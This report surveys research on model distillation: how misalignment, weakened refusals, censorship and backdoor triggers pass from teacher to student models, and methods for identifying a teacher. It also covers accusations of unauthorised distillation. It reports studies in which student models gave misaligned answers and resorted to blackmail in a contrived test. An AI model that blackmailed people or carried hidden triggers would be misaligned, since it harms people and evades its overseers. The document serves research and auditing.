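More serious traits can also pass to a student if they are strong enough in the teacher. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made teachers by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. They then used the teachers to train fresh copies of the original model, with either harmless prompts on many subjects or mathematics problems. For the general prompts, another model removed the teachers' misaligned answers. The original model gave misaligned but coherent answers to 6.7% of test prompts, while the teachers did so for 83.3% on average. The table gives the students' rates.

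| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

In the on-policy runs, the student trained only on its own text. Askin and colleagues also removed its misaligned answers before each update, but its misalignment rate was just as high. A developer could therefore inspect all the training text and still miss the source of the problem. The student inherited much less misalignment when trained on the mathematics problems, even with about six times as many examples, so the choice of prompts affects how much a student inherits.

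A teacher's weakened refusals can also pass to a student through harmless text. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed the internal signal that makes Qwen 2.5 7B refuse harmful requests, then had it answer harmless prompts. A copy of the original model trained on those answers gave unsafe responses to 60 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 6 for a copy trained on the unmodified model's answers. Llama 2 students were more resistant, giving at most 5 unsafe responses until the teacher was badly compromised, when the worst student gave 33.

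### Traits that cross between models

The small laboratory's commercial teacher probably doesn't share a starting point with its open-weight student, so subliminal learning in the strict sense is unlikely. But a student can still inherit unwanted traits from an unrelated teacher.

In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student tended to doubt that the year was 2026. It also resorted to blackmail in a contrived test that gave it the chance to use compromising information against someone. These traits largely disappeared when the student trained instead on Olmo's original answers, which other teachers had written.

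The researchers linked the blackmail to 540 prompts that led a model to role-play. Deleting these prompts made almost no difference, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with the Olmo ones removed the blackmail. They do not think this is subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models had different starting parameters. Milder versions of the behaviour in the remaining answers may have been enough to teach it, or the student may have inferred a general character from those answers.

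*Open distillation of hereditary traits* largely reproduces this with open-weight models from different companies. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed in about 5% of test runs before training on answers from Google's Gemma 4, and in 26% afterward. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, but having a Qwen model rewrite the answers to those prompts cut it to 8.7%. A smaller Qwen model trained on Gemma's answers did not pick up the trait and blackmailed in at most 1% of runs.

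Political censorship also passed from teacher to student in the same experiments. Asked about subjects such as Tiananmen, Qwen 3.5 9B denied about 44% of the documented facts in the test. A small Llama base model denied about 1% before training and about 35% after training on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts. A filter had already removed the four examples it flagged as sensitive about China, so the censorship must have come from answers on other subjects, perhaps including politics more generally.

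### Filtering and undisclosed teachers

Filtering still removes examples that teach a bad behaviour openly, but the student then generalises from the teacher's other answers to the missing cases. Supplying better answers for those cases is more effective. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another Gemma model cut the Llama student's denials from over 30% to about 5%, while adding the same prompts with Qwen's answers raised them to 48%.

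An undisclosed teacher is a safety problem as well as a legal one, because a developer has to know what to correct. If the small laboratory bought a data set that named Qwen 3.5 as the teacher, it could test its assistant on Tiananmen. If the seller hid this, the laboratory might never think to ask about Tiananmen, and it could not check whether the teacher and student shared a starting model. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it. Auditors may also be able to examine the data itself. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the training updates produced by subliminal data point partly along the teacher's steering vector. An auditor would probably still need some idea of which trait to look for.

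A teacher's hidden knowledge of a benchmark can also pass to its student. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on questions from the science benchmark GPQA and had it answer unrelated prompts. A small Qwen student trained on those answers improved from 26.3% to 31.3% on GPQA, while an ordinary teacher's answers left its score unchanged. The gain is only about ten questions, but removing test questions from the student's data would not have prevented it.

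Some hidden behaviour is much harder to pass on through text. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused at most 3% of triggered requests, close to the rate before training. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities refused up to 85.5%. A student trained only on text from an API is therefore less exposed to this kind of backdoor than one trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

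### Whether safeguards survive

When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, it warned that the resulting models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build against uses such as bioweapons development. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives no measurements to support this claim. The table combines three studies that measured unsafe answers before and after other kinds of distillation. Each study used its own test, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

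| Student | Training answers | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusals from o1-mini | 3.1% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Refusals from o1-mini | 3.1% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals from o1-mini | 3.1% | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Medical answers from Meditron | 66% | 46% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmless answers from the same model | 4% | 4% | 6% |

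The first three rows come from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They tried to make the students safer by training them on o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. All three students became less safe, although Llama's change was within the noise. About a third of the replies were borderline cases, such as careful discussions of sensitive history, and these may have blurred the line between safe and unsafe answers. When they removed these replies, the loss of safety shrank or reversed.

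The medical result, from *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), is more alarming because the student did worse than both its teacher and its own starting point. But the result is based on only 50 prompts, and the teacher was not very safe itself. The last row, from König and colleagues, shows that distillation doesn't have to do much damage when the teacher and student are the same well-behaved model.

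Other results depend on what the researchers measured. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary chat models. On harmless prompts, toxic answers rose only from 17.7% to 20.3%, but stereotyped answers roughly doubled, from 4.9% to 10.5%. But the distilled models leaked less private information.

Developers can also use a teacher to pass on safe behaviour deliberately. Askin and colleagues took students they had made misaligned and trained them with an aligned teacher on general prompts. All three training methods reduced misalignment to close to its original level. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses on-policy distillation from a teacher that refuses almost all requests, including harmless ones, and its students became safer without becoming as unhelpful as the teacher.

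Such transfer can harm a student that is poorly matched to its teacher. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), safety data from a small Qwen model lowered a DeepSeek student's average score on harmfulness tests by 14.3 points. But when the two models swapped roles, the Qwen student lost 22.6 points on reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also finds that the choice of teacher affects how safe the student becomes.

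Anthropic's warning is therefore plausible, but it applies to distillation in general. The same answers have the same effect on a student whether they came from a paid account or a fraudulent one. The choice of answers and the training that follows matter more. Anthropic says the three companies mostly sought reasoning, coding and tool use, and such data would contain few refusals to learn from. It also wouldn't include filters that run outside Claude. But each company could add its own safety training afterwards, and its model might then refuse harmful requests regardless of what it had learned from Claude.

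Neither Anthropic's statement nor *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites a study comparing the accused companies' models before and after they trained on Claude's answers. An outsider would struggle to do such a study without versions of the models from before that training. Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation "transfers or strips away safeguards" and whether it adds dangerous capabilities. The studies in the table do not settle whether it adds dangerous capabilities, because a student can become more willing to answer a harmful request without becoming more able to help.

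### Inherited design choices

In *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, Microsoft AI makes a broader argument against distillation: a model trained by imitation stays "fundamentally tied" to its teacher's design choices and copes badly with unfamiliar situations. The company gives this as a reason for training its own model without other companies' outputs, but reports no experiment that tests the claim.

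The censorship experiment supports part of the argument, since the Llama student took on a policy that its developer had not chosen and could not remove by filtering. Fine-tuning can also have a lasting effect on a model's character. In an earlier research update, Google DeepMind reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, with little from later stages such as reinforcement learning. It cautioned that other model families may differ.

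But "fundamentally tied" is too strong, because a few hundred honest answers undid most of the Llama student's censorship, and a different teacher restored the misaligned students' alignment. Students also inherit traits unevenly. In Google DeepMind's experiment, students doubted the date less than their teachers did but blackmailed more, and the choice of teacher had little effect on how much negative emotion they expressed.

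The claim about new situations needs a different test. A developer could train two copies of one base model, one on a teacher's answers and the other by reinforcement learning alone. The developer could then compare them on unfamiliar tasks and count how many examples it takes to change an unwanted habit in each. DeepSeek made a similar comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning, but it used standard benchmarks, so the results don't show which model's habits would be easier to change.

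### Similar answers from different models

If many developers use the same few teachers, their models might also grow more alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares more than 70 models on open-ended questions and finds that models from different families often give much the same response, sometimes in the same phrases. Training on other models' text is one possible cause, but developers disclose too little about their data to confirm it.

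*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) offers evidence for a different cause. In controlled experiments, fine-tuning data could reveal and amplify a tendency towards similar answers but could not introduce one. Prompting alone also made base models converge, which suggests that the tendency begins in pretraining. Shared teachers could still contribute, since pretraining data can contain text from other models. To isolate the effect of sharing a teacher, researchers could fine-tune several base models on one teacher's answers, repeat the training with a different teacher for each model, and compare how similar the models are within each of the two sets.

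## Working out which model was the teacher

The preference leakage study suggests that the answers of the small laboratory's assistant carry traces of the commercial model that taught it. An outsider who can use the assistant may therefore be able to identify that model without seeing the laboratory's invoices or training data. Researchers have found several ways to do this, but most pick the teacher from a list of candidates, and none shows whether the developer had permission to use the teacher's outputs.

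### Models that give another model's name

Asking an assistant who made it is the simplest approach, but the answer is weak evidence. A language model has no record of its own training and gives whatever name its training text made likely. Since ChatGPT's release, a lot of text has appeared on the web in which an AI assistant says OpenAI made it. A model can learn to say this from ordinary web pages even if its developer never used an OpenAI model.

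*Who do LLMs self identify as* asked 190 models short questions about their identity in eight languages. About 60% gave another model's name at least once, although the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. An earlier survey, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, found the same behaviour in 36 of 102 models. Claude models sometimes called themselves Qwen or DeepSeek, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. This is more likely to come from Chinese web text in the training data than from Anthropic training on its Chinese competitors' answers.

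A model that keeps giving the same wrong name is more suspicious than one that gives many different ones. One model in the larger survey, Perceptron Mk1, gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but the names covered more than a dozen identities. When Kimi K2 and two later versions, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Olmo's chat models consistently named ChatGPT, and their developer openly used GPT models to build their training data.

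Even a model that calls itself Claude may not resemble Claude in other ways. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs on 17 July 2026 and in none of 40 runs three days later, probably because Moonshot had changed how it served the model. K3 used one of Claude's characteristic phrases about an eighth as often as Claude did, and its punctuation was closer to GPT-5.2's than to Claude's.

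A student model can call itself by its teacher's name even after such names are deleted from the training data. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes open models fine-tuned on GPT-4o's or Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 1,000 everyday questions. The researchers had dropped every example that named a model or a laboratory, but the students still often called themselves GPT or Claude. A developer can also train a model to give the right name, so a correct answer doesn't rule out training on another model's answers.

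Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* that 7 of 27 models gave wrong names for themselves. They attributed the errors to hallucination because different models had clearly different outputs. Such differences are good evidence that a company is not reselling someone else's model under a new label, but they do not rule out distillation, because a student's outputs also differ from its teacher's. At most, a wrong name shows that text associated with the other model somehow reached the training data.

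### Patterns of grammar

A teacher's style is harder to remove than its name. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on answers from five open-weight teachers, one teacher per student, and tried to identify each student's teacher. The obvious methods failed. Measuring how closely a student's text resembled each teacher's was barely better than guessing, and teachers did not reliably give the highest probability to their own students' text.

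Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "a useful summary of" became determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by its use of the 50 most common four-word patterns. From the students' text, the classifier identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the data set, compared with 20% for guessing. On general instructions, which are closest to what the small laboratory bought, it scored 55%, slightly less than a classifier that used the words themselves.

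This method needs only text, but the classifier always outputs one of the five teachers, even if none is correct. An outsider could use it to show that a student writes more like one candidate teacher than the others, but not that the student learned from any of them.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Probabilities can mislead an auditor because some text is easy for any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, therefore compare a model with an earlier version of itself. They collect each suspect's answers to the same prompts and measure how much more likely those answers became between the two versions. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the score is

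$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $q$ is the probability under the released model and $q_0$ the probability under the earlier version. The suspect with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher. Suppose the average log-probability per token rose from −0.90 to −0.60 for suspect A's answers, and from −0.50 to −0.40 for suspect B's. The released model still gives B's answers a higher probability, but A's score is 0.30 and B's is only 0.10, so A is the better match.

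The team tested the method on 19 students they had made from four small base models and three teachers. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time, using prompts the students had not trained on. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to reveal the teacher. The team also tested the method on seven public models that had trained on DeepSeek R1's answers, and it picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven.

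It is harder to tell whether the teacher is among the suspects at all. The team named a teacher only if the leading suspect beat the runner-up by a set margin on two separate sets of prompts. After calibrating the margin on other students, they detected all 12 students of two reasoning models, but only 1 of the 7 students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out long reasoning. When they removed the real teacher from the list of suspects and left its students out of the calibration, the method wrongly named another suspect for 5 of the 19 students.

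In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) calibrated their test by training some Llama models on a Qwen teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers. They then compared a suspect model's score with the scores of both groups. In a preliminary study with one teacher, the test detected every distilled model at a 2% significance level.

The reference-based method needs more access than many outsiders have. An auditor has to compute the probability of chosen text under both versions of the model, which usually requires their weights. The auditor may also need the teacher's reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they identified none of its seven students. This is a serious limitation for commercial teachers whose traces are hidden.

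The team also examined models whose developers had not named a teacher. Alibaba released a preview of QwQ-32B in November 2024 and the finished model in March 2025, and R1 came out in between. Among nine candidate teachers, R1's answers gained the most probability between the two versions. When the team tested R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. R1 also tended to use unusual Unicode characters, another possible trace of o1. But the test of R1 used a much smaller DeepSeek model as the earlier version, and the researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these results preliminary.

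An outside auditor with a suitable earlier version of a model could use this method to show that the model moved towards one suspected teacher's answers during a particular stretch of training, but not who collected those answers or how.

### Text alone, after further training

An outsider can often see only the current model's text, and the developer may have trained the model further since the distillation. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed SCOUT for this situation in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. They send the same $N$ prompts to the model and to every suspected teacher, and count sequences of three to five parts of speech in the answers. Each suspect's average counts form its profile. They discard the 15% of sequences that vary least between suspects, then measure the distance $\delta_{ik}$ between the model's answer to prompt $i$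 and suspect $k$'s profile.

Some suspects write in such an ordinary way that almost any text looks close to theirs. To correct for this, Jang and colleagues use the other suspects as a baseline:

$$Z_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_{ik}-\mu_{ik}}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_{ik}$ is the average distance from the other suspects' answers to suspect $k$'s profile on the same prompt, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of those distances over all prompts. The lowest score indicates the best match. Suppose the model's distance from suspect A is 0.30, and the other suspects average 0.32 with a spread of 0.05. The score for A is −0.4. Suppose also that the model's distance from suspect B is 0.34, and the others average 0.42 with a spread of 0.04. The score for B is −2.0, so B is the better match, although A is closer in raw distance. If the two lowest scores are too close together, the auditor doesn't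 name a teacher.

Jang and colleagues tested this on twelve public models built by further training two of R1's Qwen students, mostly with reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of the twelve each method traced to R1 when choosing among ten suspects, on two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of everyday prompts.

| Method | Mathematics | Everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
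| Reference-based, with the original base model | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Reference-based, with R1's student as the earlier version | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Grammar classifier | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| Asking another language model, Solar Pro 4 | 12 and 12 | 1 and 1 |

When the earlier version is already R1's student, the reference-based method measures only what changed after the distillation, so it mostly misses R1. SCOUT traced every model on all four sets, but all twelve had the same teacher and came from the same family of base models. The researchers also tested SCOUT on 19 new students trained on mathematics and 19 trained on conversation, with three teachers in each group. It identified the teacher of 18 students in the mathematics group and 15 in the conversation group. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list, SCOUT did not identify another model as the teacher.

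Adding several closely related models to the list of candidate teachers made SCOUT much worse at picking the exact teacher. Jang and colleagues also found that later fine-tuning could make an earlier teacher impossible to identify, so they warn that "non-detection does not establish non-use".

In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted a small language model separately to text from each of three suspected teachers, GPT, Claude and Gemini. They then checked which version gave a new text the largest boost in probability relative to unrelated models' text. This method identified the teachers of all six students whose teachers were known, matching 63% to 94% of each student's texts to the right family. Among models with no disclosed teacher, MiniMax-M2.7 matched Claude in 94% of its texts, and Kimi-K2.6 and GLM 5.2 each matched Claude in about 85%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched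 GPT in 91%.

Those shares are as high as those for known students, but they show only which of three families each model most resembles. For two models with no reported distillation from these families, Falcon3 and Granite 3.0, most texts matched none of the three. Both date from 2024, though, when there was less text from recent AI models on the web. Ko and colleagues tested five more models, including Grok-4.7, and all five most resembled GPT. Their developers may have trained them on GPT's answers, or GPT-like prose may have become so common that many models learn it indirectly.

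### Tracing single sentences

Liu and colleagues compare each sentence's probability under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student, which can also show where a teacher's influence appears in an answer. They use the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long and short sentences are comparable.

For example, a sentence with a probability of 0.6 under the teacher and 0.1 under the original student is attributed to the teacher, and one with the reverse probabilities is attributed to the student. When the teacher and the original student give similar probabilities and the distilled student gives a much higher one, distillation has strengthened a habit both already had. When all three probabilities are similar, the sentence provides little evidence of its origin.

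This method requires access to the original student and a teacher named in advance. LIMO-v2, one of the models Liu and colleagues examined, had several teachers, so they repeated the analysis with different ones. Whichever teacher they used, they still found one of their main patterns, that strengthened habits were common late in correct answers. An outsider could use the method to show which sentences fit a named teacher better than they fit the original student, but another model with similar prose might fit them just as well.

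### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can prepare for later detection by adding a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, to its model's text. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. The provider secretly chooses a quarter of the vocabulary as a "green list" and trains three experts to favour the tokens on it. To check a text, the provider runs it through the watermarked model to find the positions where those experts are active, then counts how many of the tokens that immediately follow are on the list.

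An unwatermarked copy of the model gives the probability $\mu_t$ of a green token at each of these positions. If $H$ is the actual number of green tokens, the detection score is

$$Z = \frac{H-\sum_t \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mu_t(1-\mu_t)}}$$

If there are 100 such positions and each has a 25% chance of a green token, the expected count is 25. A count of 38 gives a score of 3.0. The researchers set the threshold so that it flagged about 1% of innocent text from any of four sources: people, the unwatermarked model, a different model family, and a harmlessly fine-tuned copy.

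They then trained Llama 3 8B, which has no experts, on passages from a watermarked teacher. The detector flagged 79.2% of the student's texts when the teacher was OLMoE and 81.1% when it was a DeepSeek model. It flagged 1.4% and 1.3% of the texts from control students trained on the same teachers' unwatermarked output.

These rates are for single texts, but an auditor can collect many texts from one model. Twenty texts would produce about 16 flags for a student of the watermarked teacher and fewer than one for a control student. If the errors were independent, a control student would get five or more flags less than once in 100,000 audits. But the errors may not be independent, because a pattern unrelated to the watermark can recur in every text a model produces.

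The watermark lowered the teachers' benchmark accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, but made their text somewhat less natural by one measure. Detection needs longer texts, and at 100 tokens it caught only about half of those from the watermarked teachers. When another model paraphrased the teachers' text, detection fell to 34.9% for OLMoE and 57.0% for DeepSeek. *Watermark Basins* (2026) also lists rewriting the teacher's traces before training as one thing that weakens its test for students of a watermarked teacher.

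Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, put the signal in the meaning of sentences, where it should survive paraphrasing better. They train a model to structure its conclusions in certain secret ways when it answers questions on one subject, such as medical diagnosis. The owner then asks a suspected student 100 new questions and claims it only if more than 22 of its conclusions have one of these structures. A student passed this threshold even when only 5% of its training data came from the chosen subject.

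Of these methods, a watermark could give an outsider the strongest evidence, because ordinary similarities between models shouldn't reproduce a random secret pattern. The provider should lodge the secret with someone else beforehand, to show that it didn't choose the pattern after seeing the student's text. Even then, the watermark would show only that the teacher's text had reached the student. The student's developer might have bought a data set that contained the text or collected it from the web. Watermarks also can't settle disputes over answers a provider sent out before it began watermarking.

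### Shared teachers, mixed data and chains

Without a watermark, detection depends on resemblance, and two models that learned from the same teacher will resemble each other. If that teacher isn't among the candidates, an auditor may mistake another of its students for the teacher. A similar error may have occurred when Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models and found that DeepSeek R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as likely teachers. GPT-OSS, R1 and QwQ may all have been influenced by o1, which ranked low because OpenAI hides its reasoning traces. The researchers also had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison, so they used GPT-2 XL, a much older model. They call the conclusion highly uncertain.

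The reference-based method assumes at most one teacher, but many data sets mix answers from several. Jang and colleagues did find traces of both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Dream-7B, whose fine-tuning data includes answers from both, but they knew from the model's documentation which teachers to look for. A commercial model that only ranked answers would probably be harder to detect, because it wrote none of the text the student learned from.

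Long chains can lead an auditor to miss a teacher's role or overstate it. In Lambert's example, the PDF converter trained on GPT's outputs mostly copies the PDFs' text, so little of GPT's style would reach the final model and a style test would probably miss GPT's role. But if a small model trained on GPT's outputs cleans web pages by rewriting them, it could pass on GPT's style. An auditor might then conclude that the final model's developer had trained directly on GPT's answers, even though the developer had never sent GPT a prompt. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their method would identify if one model writes the answers and another rewrites them.

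### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate test can produce many false accusations if few models learned from the suspected teacher. Suppose a test catches 80% of the models distilled from that teacher and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 10 of 100 models learned from the teacher, the test will on average correctly flag 8 of them and wrongly flag 4.5 of the other 90, so only 64% of its flags (8 of 12.5) will be right.

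| Distilled models among 100 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 50 | 40 | 2.5 | 94% |

Testing a model against more candidate teachers raises the chance of a false match. If each test has an independent 5% chance of a false match, an auditor who checks a model against ten candidates, none of which was its teacher, has about a 40% chance of at least one false match.

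The false-flag rate is also hard to measure with so few test models. SCOUT named no substitute teacher for any of the 19 students in either group, but a test with a false-flag rate of nearly 15% would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 19 independent students. At a 15% rate, only 37% of flags would be correct in the example with 10 distilled models.

A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first test's. If both tests have the accuracy in the example and 10 of the 100 models are distilled, about 97% of the models that both flag are in fact distilled. But two tests of writing style are likely to make the same mistakes, so it is better to combine one with a different kind of evidence. Anthropic based its accusations on account and traffic records, including fraudulent accounts, proxy services and unusual patterns of prompts.

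## Who has been accused of unauthorised distillation, and on what evidence

Suppose the company that sold the small laboratory its fifty thousand answers suspects that the laboratory used them to build a competing model. The company's logs record which accounts sent the prompts, when they sent them and who paid, but not what the laboratory did with the answers. To prove its case, the company would have to show that the laboratory controlled the accounts, that it put the answers into its training data, and that a particular model learned from them. The company can establish the first from its logs, but the other two remain inferences unless the laboratory publishes what it did or someone there testifies about it.

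American companies and agencies have accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models, mostly on evidence that only the accusers have seen. The clearest admissions come from papers by Chinese researchers and from Elon Musk, speaking about his own American company.

### OpenAI's suspicion of DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Later that month, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it gave no details. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. Neither company published any records.

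DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when the journal Nature published its R1 paper. The company's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages in its base model's pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model might have learned from those models indirectly.

Both accounts could be true. People linked to DeepSeek may have collected data that the company used for testing or for some other model. The denial also covers only reasoning examples, not other kinds of data. The preliminary finding that R1's text resembles that of OpenAI's o1 doesn't settle the matter, because the resemblance could come from copied examples or from text that DeepSeek picked up on the web.

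In a memo to Congress in early 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Just Security quotes OpenAI as telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models". This was more specific than the accusation in the 2025 reports, which mentioned only people linked to DeepSeek.

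### Anthropic's three campaigns

Anthropic published the most detailed accusation by a company on 23 February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
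| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

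In some of its prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric. Anthropic concluded that DeepSeek was using Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning. If so, traffic records may be the only evidence available to anyone outside DeepSeek, because Claude's scores would leave little trace in the student model's writing.

A provider cannot easily tell whether a grading request is for training or testing, because developers also use strong models to grade answers when they test their own systems, and a single request looks the same in both cases. Testing could even explain the total, since 30 benchmarks of 500 questions, each run ten times, would produce 150,000 exchanges. The content of other prompts makes that explanation less likely. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which are useful for training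 a model to avoid those subjects but not much use for a benchmark. They also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which is a natural way to produce training data.

Anthropic was watching MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax could have done this to collect training data or because its programmers wanted the best coding assistant. US agencies later said that MiniMax had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Anthropic does not explain how it distinguished software development from distillation, although it doesn't offer commercial access in China for either.

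Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a description of the evidence and one prompt that approximates those it saw. Readers have no logs to examine, so they have to trust Anthropic's account of who sent the prompts and its judgment of why. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026), a policy researcher, carefully described the traffic as interactions that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts".

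Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, includes no reply from the accused companies. He reports that sceptical commentators online pointed to complaints about how Anthropic collected its own data, including a case over scraping Reddit. He adds that in 2025 Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. These disputes damage Anthropic's standing to complain, but they are not evidence about whether the 24,000 accounts existed.

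### Washington takes up the complaint

Google made a similar complaint early in the year. According to The Decoder, Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini and blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a separate statement.

The US government then took up the companies' accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused China of distilling American models. He also argued that the abilities of models built this way may not last as American companies get better at stopping distillation. A later State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

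Those are the three companies Anthropic had named in February. The officials may have had their own intelligence, but they published none with these statements, so their memo and cable shouldn't count as separate confirmation. OpenAI's memo about DeepSeek is better corroboration because OpenAI was monitoring a different service.

### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a much longer accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

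The agencies wrote the advisory to help American companies detect and hinder distillation. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* calls it "an attribution exercise, not an enforcement action". The two longest entries, on DeepSeek and Moonshot, list the teacher models each company used and the skills it wanted. They give no account numbers, traffic samples or sources for these lists, but anyone can compare the lists with public release dates.

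According to the agencies, DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 less than a month later. Of the twelve teachers, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available by then. The table shows which DeepSeek models seven of the teachers could have helped train, assuming DeepSeek had no access to the teachers before their public release.

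| Listed teacher | Public release | Original V3 and R1 | Last R1 update, 28 May 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | No | Barely | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | No | No | Yes |
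| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | No | No | Yes |

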